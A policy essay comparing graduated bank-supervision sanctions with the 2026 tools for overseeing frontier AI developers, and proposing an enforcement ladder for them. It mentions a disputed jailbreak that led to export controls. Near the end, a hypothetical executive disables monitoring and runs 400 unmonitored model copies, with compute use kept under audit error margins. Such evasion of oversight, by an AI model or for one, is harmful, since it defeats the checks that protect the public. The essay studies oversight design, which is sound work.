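Examiners could not have justified a warning on financial grounds, because the sums looked too small. The $5 million that the bank expected to pay customers was about two hours' profit at its 2017 rate. The scandal eventually cost billions, but the agencies want the financial effect of a practice to be direct, clear and predictable, and no examiner in 2010 could have predicted a settlement ten years later. It would also be circular to justify a warning by the penalties that regulators might impose if the bank ignored it.

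The remaining basis for an MRA is a violation of law. But the agencies will not issue MRAs over breaches of federal consumer financial laws at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave the CFPB the job of supervising large banks under those laws. This excludes the most obvious candidate, the law under which the CFPB fined Wells Fargo in 2016.

Other laws could still apply. Employees who forged signatures and invented contact details were creating false bank records, a federal crime that the bank's 2020 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice covered. A law against falsifying bank records is almost certainly banking-related, and the employees' conduct would have met at least two of the four tests for a substantive violation. The general federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which OCC examiners reviewed at the bank in 2013, may also qualify.

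Examiners would have needed proof to use either law. In early 2010 they had complaints but no confirmed violations, because they had not traced the complaints to customers' accounts. Under the new rule, such a suspicion justifies only an observation.

If examiners had done the tracing, though, the new rule might have produced a better MRA than the old one did. When an MRA addresses a substantive violation, the OCC allows it to require whatever is needed to prevent a repeat. One MRA about falsified accounts could have covered sales targets, pay and complaints, and it would have been harder to close with a new procedure than the 2010 finding was. It could also have required a search of old account records, since the OCC still permits lookbacks for widespread fraud.

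A notice of deficiency could fill much of the remaining gap, since the OCC can issue one when serious control failures at a large bank don't meet the MRA standard. The OCC sent Wells Fargo such a notice in 2015, but by then the complaints had been coming in for more than five years.

The notice is also a bigger step than an MRA, because the OCC counts it as an informal enforcement action. If a governance failure meets neither test for an MRA, examiners can now only make an observation, which the bank may ignore, or take an enforcement action, which they must clear with the OCC's lawyers. Examiners who repeatedly extended the deadline on an MRA would probably have hesitated to issue a notice.

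The tool may also become weaker for the smaller of the large banks. In a May 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren objected to an OCC proposal to ease governance standards for banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets. That range includes TD Bank's US business but not Wells Fargo, which is far above it.

The Fed would also find it harder today to justify its 2018 order against Wells Fargo, which concerned weak governance at a highly profitable company. Under the April 2026 guidance, staff would need to show an abnormal probability of abnormal financial harm, rely on a violation of law, or get an exception from the vice chair for supervision.

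### Evidence from many banks

Two famous cases can't show whether closer supervision is usually worthwhile. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that each regional Reserve Bank spends extra hours on the largest banks in its own district. A bank can therefore get more attention in a district of small banks than a bank of the same size gets in a district of larger ones. They matched similar banks that got different amounts of attention and found that the closely watched ones had less risky loan portfolios, less volatile results and smaller losses in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

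Less supervision seems to increase risk-taking. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost much of its staff. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the institutions under that office then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere. Because the move had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, the weaker supervision is a plausible cause. But those were small lenders in a very different industry, and the office lost staff, whereas the 2026 rule restricts one kind of warning.

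*Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca, 2016) is more directly relevant to the 2026 rule because it analyzes the text of the Fed's own MRAs and MRIAs. Larger and more complex banks received more findings, and more profitable banks received fewer. This suggests that examiners did not issue findings at random, but it does not show that the findings made banks safer.

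In *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2017) studied formal orders against US banks from 2000 to 2010. After orders about core financial problems, banks reduced risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets and bad loans as a share of total loans, but did not increase their capital. Supervisors choose troubled banks for such orders, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

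*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors foresee most failures. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, stricter supervision made troubled banks admit losses, pay smaller dividends and close sooner. That reduced the cost to the FDIC but also reduced lending.

This research is a reason to worry about anything that weakens supervision overall. It is much less useful for judging the agencies' 2026 decision to keep warnings about finances and drop many about management. To test that decision, researchers would need to compare banks that received governance findings with similar banks that did not, and see which later lost money. The agencies have the confidential records needed for such a study, but they adopted the rule without publishing one.

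## What governments can do to an AI developer in 2026

Bank supervisors can move from warnings to orders, and they argue about when to do so. In June 2026 the US government had no such sequence for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials were worried about a flaw in the safeguards of an Anthropic model. They said they asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Their next step took two models off the market worldwide.

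### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, it had to cut off Americans as well (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By late that evening, it was disabling all access to both models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

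The letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a license for a certain export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had often used these letters to stop US companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered almost everyone who is not American. The government had also never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

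Defying the letter would have risked prosecution under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind these rules. A willful violation can bring a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted decisions under that law from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies. A company can still go to court, but it must argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A bank has a clearer way to challenge a temporary order in court.

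It is doubtful that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Export rules clearly cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computers could use to run a copy. But ordinary users never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get text back. The part of the ban that covered foreigners inside the United States depended on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as exporting it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department's own Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

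The government's best argument is probably that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for a model when it doesn't for a program. Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build things like hacking tools. That could justify blocking those answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

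The provisions that the Commerce Department cited were also an odd fit for the ban. One concerns military-intelligence use by parties from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the ban applied to Canadians and Germans. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department could in principle have put model weights on its public control list instead, but the category it needed came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

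The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

### The stated reason and the way back

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. He said the jailbreak was serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon, and that export controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused to act.

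Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Both sides had obvious interests, and outsiders could not check either account. If Anthropic was right about the other models, it is hard to explain why the government restricted only Fable and Mythos and reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable ones. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, a designation the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. This made the restrictions look like punishment to some observers, though it doesn't prove that the jailbreak was harmless.

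A bank examiner with a similar worry would normally have written a matter requiring attention (MRA), so both sides would have had the same document to argue about. Even a temporary order would have required a finding of likely harm, whereas Rozenshtein called the export letter "standardless".

It is also unclear what Anthropic had to do to regain permission. Formally, it could apply for a license or persuade BIS to withdraw the requirement. Getting a license for each foreign user would have been hopeless for a mass-market product, which left persuasion. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to state publicly which steps would remove the threat. If Sacks described the earlier request accurately, the main condition was presumably fixing the jailbreak.

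The controls lasted until the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, based their withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a controlled item reaching the wrong user. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, and Anthropic had been working with the government in the meantime. The company said it would start restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). The models returned on July 1, nineteen days after the letter.

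That is very fast by banking standards. Wells Fargo needed more than seven years to get its asset cap lifted. But Wells Fargo, its customers and its competitors could all read the four conditions in a public order on the day the bank signed it. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter to Anthropic. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16, but readers still could not tell which military-intelligence uses the government had in mind. Another developer trying to avoid the same treatment would have learned only that a jailbreak of some severity might lead to it.

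### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process has these parts:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
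- The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

The president added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Just Security noted in a separate article that creating one would have required an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May, without a framework, to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's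 *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government restricted Anthropic's models. On June 26, two weeks after the letter, it launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The delay lasted only about twelve days, and the framework under which the government might have requested it did not exist yet.

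De Mooy (2026) wrote that the agencies had reportedly finished the framework in early August and that the White House had decided to keep it secret. It was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that the public did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer that joins may still share its models with other governments.

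In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argued that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standards for a model, helps decide who gets it early, and approves the date of its public release. Companies know from Anthropic's experience what might happen if they refuse. Conner accepted that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objected that a president can do this in secret and without authority from Congress, and could favor some companies or customers over others.

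The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion in July. It thought the informal version was worse than formal licensing because a company has almost no way to dispute it.

The GPT-5.6 launch supports this argument fairly well. OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and opened the model to everyone only after the government agreed. But one launch is weak evidence for a whole system, and OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including its contract with the Pentagon. Nobody outside the government and the companies can say what would happen to a developer that refused such a request.

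Banks act on MRAs because heavier measures may follow, and OpenAI may have complied for a similar reason. But an AI developer had only one example to judge from, while a banker can look up the measures in the OCC's public manual and the U.S. Code and knows roughly in what order to expect them.

### The September Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to safety commitments at the White House. Microsoft, which had accepted government testing in May, was not among them. The companies promised controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to run those controls, outside audits, and review by an independent board committee. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported the agreement's official name as the "Joint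 Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though it is better known as the Accord.

The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some in a meeting on December 3 with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The task force had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed the new deadlines:

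| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

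Some of these promises are easier to keep than they look. A company can meet the first audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan pointed out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors may also start a month before the companies have standards to audit against. Those standards are internal, so each company could decide how strict to make them. The companies will only "aim" to hold a meeting for the board review, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

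The controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. This became a practical concern after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the breach.

The Accord has no announced penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball reported no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can still treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, although Trump left it out when naming the agencies that would deal with AI problems. The administration could also threaten another export letter, but that would be an odd response to a lapse such as hiring an auditor three weeks late. Embarrassment may work better, at least for companies that want government contracts or new investors.

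The Accord is close to what bank supervisors call a memorandum of understanding (MOU), but an MOU deals with faults that examiners have already found at one bank. All six companies made the same promises before anyone had audited them, and the announced terms do not name an agency that will check the result or a heavier measure that would follow. The San Francisco Fed could reject Wells Fargo's choice of outside reviewers, but the White House announced no similar veto over the AI companies' auditors.

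Trump opposes a federal AI law, and Congress has not agreed on one. The laws that set penalties specifically for frontier AI developers therefore come from the European Union and two US states.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the widest set of powers. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act of 2024. All of these providers must document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

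From mildest to most severe, the Commission can do the following to a provider:

1. *Request information* (Article 91). The Commission can demand documents, stating why it wants them and by when. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.
2. *Evaluate the model* (Article 92). The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to it, including to source code. It may do this if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
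3. *Request measures* (Article 93). The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its obligations. It can also tell it to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
4. *Restrict, withdraw or recall the model* (also Article 93).

A useful step comes between the second and the third. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to make specific changes, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This is the nearest thing in AI law to a bank's written agreement with its supervisor, because the provider helps write the terms and is then bound by them.

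The later steps are requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the underlying rules, giving misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it has a right to be heard before the Commission decides. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

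The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. Above that point the maximum grows with turnover, unlike the top tier of US bank fines. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' turnover.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, until August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would postpone many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but would not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. In December 2026 those powers were four months old, so it was too early to know how readily the Commission would escalate.

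### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that got the same abilities from less computation could fall outside the law.

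A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also follow that framework, which makes otherwise voluntary promises legally binding. It must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. However, the developer writes the framework itself and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment can try to weaken it first.

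Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Multiple violations could raise the total, and a lawsuit would bring document requests and bad publicity, which probably worry a large developer more than the fine. But the state cannot use SB 53 to order a model off the market. Much also depends on how officials carry out the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) expects California's choices to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

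New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Under the amended act, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

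The attorney general sues for penalties in New York too. New York is unusual in having a new office inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks with New York charters. The office will collect information from large developers, assess them and publish a yearly report. It can also write regulations and charge developers for its costs, much as bank supervisors charge banks.

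DFS has experience with severe sanctions, having closed Signature Bank in March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its power over banks comes from banking law and the charters it issues, but an AI developer needs no charter from New York, so DFS has no charter to revoke. The new office can bring in people who know how to examine a company and follow up on a finding, and it will probably produce better information than California gets. If it finds a serious fault, it will still depend on the attorney general to show that the developer broke one of the act's fairly narrow duties.

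### The banking ladder and its missing steps

The table lists these powers beside the banking measures they most resemble. "Empty" means that no US, EU, California or New York power described above serves the same purpose as the banking measure.

| Banking measure | Nearest power over an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Regular examination | EU model evaluation; voluntary testing before release in the US | The EU needs a specific reason to evaluate, and US testing needs the developer's agreement |
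| MRA or MRIA | Empty in the US; the EU's structured dialogue comes closest | Officials can ask for a fix, but no set procedure produces a written finding with a deadline |
| MOU | The White House Accord | Same promises from six companies, not tied to faults at any of them |
| Written agreement | EU commitments made binding; a developer's own framework under SB 53 | The California developer can rewrite its framework |
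| Cease-and-desist order | EU request for measures | The Commission enforces it through fines |
| Temporary order before a hearing | US "is informed" letter | No finding of likely harm, and narrower access to the courts |
| Asset cap | Empty | Governments can restrict a model, but not the developer's growth |
| Civil money penalty | Fines under the EU AI Act, SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | Large in the EU, very small in the two states |
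| Removal or ban of an individual | Empty | |
| Validation of a correction | Empty; the Accord's auditors come closest | The companies hire the auditors and set the standards |
| Automatic capital triggers | Empty | |
| Receivership | Empty | The EU can recall a model, but cannot take over the company |

The gaps matter most when a company is slow to correct an ordinary fault. Suppose an outside auditor finds in March 2027 that a developer's monitoring misses half the cases where its models enter a computer system without permission. The developer promises to fix this by June but hasn't finished by September. At a bank, examiners would have a written finding and a missed deadline by then, and could move to a memorandum of understanding or an order.

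The White House could call the chief executive. If that failed, it could try to stretch export controls to cover the problem, at the risk of shutting down the whole product over one bad internal control. California could sue for a small penalty if the developer had broken its own published framework or failed to report a serious incident. The office in New York could criticize the delay in its next annual report.

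The European Commission would have more powers. It could demand the auditor's findings, test the monitoring, make the developer's new deadline binding, and fine the developer if it missed the deadline again. But these powers apply to models on the EU market. If the developer kept its best model out of Europe, or used it only inside the company, the Commission might have no authority over it.

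## Which graduated sanctions an AI overseer would need

In 2026 US officials could ask a frontier AI developer to fix a fault, or they could force its models off the market, as they did with Anthropic's in June. They had few options in between. Research on how regulators get companies to comply suggests that this gap also weakens the requests, because a company can ignore a request if it doubts that officials would carry out their only threat.

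### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite published the best-known theory of graduated enforcement in 1992. They pictured a regulator's measures as a pyramid, rising from persuasion at the base through warning letters, fines and criminal charges to the loss of the company's license at the tip. The regulator starts at the base, where most cases should stay, moves up if the company does not cooperate and moves back down once it does.

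Braithwaite explained the reasoning in an earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. Managers want to make money, but most also want to obey the law, and which motive prevails depends on the situation. If a regulator only persuades, companies will exploit it whenever doing so is profitable. If it punishes first, it loses the goodwill of managers who meant to comply. It also wastes money, since mine inspectors who prosecute every fault spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

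Intermediate sanctions can deter delay when a shutdown is too unlikely to do so. Suppose a repair would cost a developer $100 million, and the regulator's only sanction is a shutdown that would cost the developer $5 billion. If the developer sees a 1 percent chance of a shutdown over one missed deadline, delay costs it $50 million on average, so it delays. If the regulator also has a restriction that would cost the developer $300 million, and officials would impose it half the time, delay costs at least $150 million on average and the repair is cheaper. The shutdown is still useful because without it a rich developer could put up with the restriction.

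Braithwaite suggested that a regulator can achieve more by talking when its top sanction is harsher. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found a group of "benign big guns", including the central bank, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. But the study could not measure which regulators got better results, and Braithwaite called the idea tentative. Wells Fargo is a counterexample, because the OCC had severe powers throughout the years when the bank's fake accounts went uncorrected. Those powers did little good because nobody at the bank had reason to expect the OCC to use them.

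Later evidence is mixed. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists several studies as evidence that the approach works, but he invented the theory, so he is not a neutral judge of the literature. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the "benign big gun" as a general theory because protest movements with a violent wing succeed less often than strictly peaceful ones. That finding concerns armed struggle and has little bearing on fines for companies.

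Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collected the main criticisms of the pyramid, and several of them apply strongly to AI:

- If a risk is potentially catastrophic, the regulator may need to start near the top.
- Competition often influences companies more than regulators do. A developer that fears losing a race may accept a fine as a cost of staying in it.
- When several agencies oversee one company, it may not know whose demands matter.
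- Officials may hesitate to escalate because they fear the political consequences or lack evidence that would stand up in court. Fed staff hesitated over Silicon Valley Bank for similar reasons.
- The top sanction may be so severe that nobody believes the threat.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that basing sanctions on cooperation is unfair, because a polite company that has done widespread harm is punished lightly while a rude one is punished heavily for a small fault. An AI overseer could avoid much of this unfairness by considering the possible harm as well as the company's attitude, and by skipping the milder sanctions when the harm could be severe.

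### Proposals for supervising developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and influential plan. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry. It called for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. For enforcement, it discussed giving an agency the power to penalize violations and requiring licenses to release or even develop the most capable models.

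A year later, in *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how specific the standards should be. They recommended starting mostly with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them. Regulators would add more detailed rules as they learned. The advice assumes, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators still know too little to write good rules. If those assumptions are wrong, they accept that more rules might be better from the start.

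Broad principles suit a confidential finding, because examiners can use them to criticize faults that nobody foresaw. They are a poor basis for banning an executive or suspending a model, because the company would reasonably ask a court what "safe" required of it. An overseer would therefore need specific rules for its most severe measures sooner than for its mild ones.

Approval regulation requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US government's procedure for certifying aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a model above some threshold of computation. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements the model must meet and the experiments that would prove it met them. The regulator would allow release only if the model passed.

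The report lists unapproved use, including use inside the company, among the main difficulties. An aircraft maker gains little by secretly flying an uncertified plane, but an AI developer can gain a lot from a model it never sells, for example by using it to build the next one. An overseer therefore has to supervise what happens inside the company as well as approve releases.

The legal scholar Peter Wills makes the fullest case for supervising AI developers the way bank supervisors oversee banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, he proposes prohibiting certain activities, such as training above a computing threshold, unless the company submits to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents and observe meetings. They could offer informal guidance at first, and later delay a release, require changes to a model or revoke a license. Wills's full article, *Regulatory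 Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits the argument to cases where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Those risks include officials growing too close to the companies and hackers targeting the secrets supervisors hold.

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how an AI overseer could staff and run its examinations. In 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay counts three to six US companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of the same size would total at most 120 people. Examiners would look at logs of what models write, including their reasoning, and at versions of the models without safeguards. Those who need full access to a model would work at the company's offices, so that no copy leaves the building. To keep examiners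 independent, the overseer could rotate them at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they had supervised, and examine the same topic at several companies at once.

An AI overseer could regulate models or companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) favors regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, as US law regulates companies in finance and insurance. Regulating companies suits escalating sanctions because careless management endangers every model a company has. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) examines creating registers for frontier models. An overseer would need such a register to know which unreleased models exist.

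The FRONTIER bill in Congress would require independent audits and incident reports, create an emergency power and override some state laws. It would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as mainly a bill about visibility, with a drastic power attached. If that is right, the bill would still lack many of the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid.

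Some AI companies already give outside reviewers access to internal information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw confidential material when it assessed an Anthropic risk report for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic gave it a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In September 2026, Anthropic announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These arrangements suggest that outside review is practical, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the reviewers find something serious.

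### A candidate ladder

The measures below adapt the banking ladder to an AI developer. The deadlines are illustrative, and much shorter than a bank's.

| Measure | Trigger | Evidence needed | Deadline | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential finding | A safety or security control does not work, or the company departs from its own safety framework | A failed test, or records that show the fault | Plan in 5 days, repair in 30 | Examiners repeat the failed test and the control passes |
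| Written commitment | The company misses the repair date, or the fault returns | The finding and proof of the missed date or the new fault | Board signs in 7 days, repair in 30 more | The control passes two tests 30 days apart |
| Public order | The company breaks its commitment, seriously violates the law or misleads examiners | Written findings that a court can review | Draft in 14 days; the company signs or contests it in 14 more | Every essential requirement passes a test |
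| Outside reviewer | The company's own reports have proved wrong | An important report that the records contradict | Overseer appoints the reviewer in 10 days | The company's reports match the reviewer's for six months |
| Limits on new training, internal use or release | The fault could cause severe harm before the company repairs it | A dangerous capability together with a failed control | Immediate; lapses after 30 days unless a panel renews it after a hearing | The control passes two tests 30 days apart; the overseer must decide within 7 days of the second |
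| Removal of an individual | The person knowingly bypassed a control or misled examiners | Access records, messages or testimony that link the person to the act | Access ends at once; hearing within 30 days | The ban ends on a fixed date or on appeal |
| Suspension of all frontier work | The company breaches a limit, or no narrower limit can contain the danger | Proof of the breach, or strong evidence of imminent severe harm | Immediate; lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it | The company accounts for every copy of the model, then moves down to narrower limits |

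When a company misses a deadline, the next measure should follow unless a senior official outside the examination team records and signs a reason for waiting. At Wells Fargo, examiners could extend the deadline on the complaint finding three times without having to defend the decision. An order should also specify the next limit in advance, as TD Bank's does.

The exit tests check whether a control works, not whether the plan for it is good, because Wells Fargo spent more than two years failing to write plans the Fed would accept. The overseer also has deadlines for reviewing a company's finished work, because the company has less reason to hurry if nobody has to review it.

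An AI overseer could keep a finding confidential until the developer fixes the problem and then publish it, because news of an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. The reason for secrecy is different in banking, where news of a fault might lead depositors to withdraw their money all at once. The overseer could limit confidentiality to perhaps 90 days, with exceptions for details that would still be dangerous to publish.

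The overseer should choose the outside reviewer and the company should pay, whereas Wells Fargo hired its own.

Suspension should normally leave older models in service, for the same reason that the Fed let Wells Fargo keep serving its customers in 2018.

### Executives who bypass the controls

Halden is a hypothetical developer with an unreleased model that it uses for its own research. Under its safety framework, two members of the safety team must approve any use of the model outside a monitored system. On March 6, 2028, the head of research switches off the monitoring and runs 400 copies of the model for ten days. The copies work on a successor and prepare a campaign against two directors who want to slow the company down.

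This case is harder to handle than an ordinary control failure, because the people who would normally receive the examiners' letter are the ones responsible. An unmonitored model that does the work of hundreds of experts also gives its users an advantage over their own board. If the model were capable enough, they might use it against a government.

Records of computing use might not reveal the episode. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing time by type of work and that auditors check the logs. They estimate that strong audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tries to cheat. If each copy of Halden's model needs eight chips, the 400 copies use 3,200 of the company's 200,000 chips, or 1.6 percent, which is well within that margin of error.

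An engineer tells the overseer on March 20. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger legal protection for people who come forward, and this case would depend on it. The next day, examiners ask the head of research about the missing logs, who attributes them to routine maintenance. Wells Fargo's examiners might have recorded that answer without checking it, but Halden's examiners compare it with the access records and the data center's schedule, and by March 23 they know it is false.

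On March 24 the overseer skips the confidential finding and the written commitment. It bars Halden from running the model outside the monitored system or using the model's work to train a successor. It also ends the head of research's access and starts looking for an outside reviewer, whom it must appoint by April 3. Halden receives a draft public order on April 7 and signs it on April 21.

At the hearing on April 20, the panel bans the head of research for five years because the access records are clear. The engineer believes that the chief executive approved the plan, but no message proves it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* points out that finance has the same problem. Firms make employees use company email and phones so that supervisors can check their communications, but two people can still talk privately in person. The panel gives the reviewer a veto over any change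 to the monitoring instead of banning the chief executive.

The panel also renews the limits until May 23. The repaired control passes its first test on April 14 and its second on May 14. The overseer lifts the limits on May 21, after 58 days. Under the OCC's 180-day target, Halden might not have seen a proposed order until September 17.

The timetable depends on the engineer having come forward. Without the engineer's report, the overseer might have learned of the episode only from the campaign against the directors, or not at all.

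### What to cap in place of assets

Total assets were a convenient target for the Fed because it could count them, and because a cap on them cost Wells Fargo money every quarter it delayed the required reforms. Nothing at an AI developer is both as easy to count and as expensive for the company to have capped.

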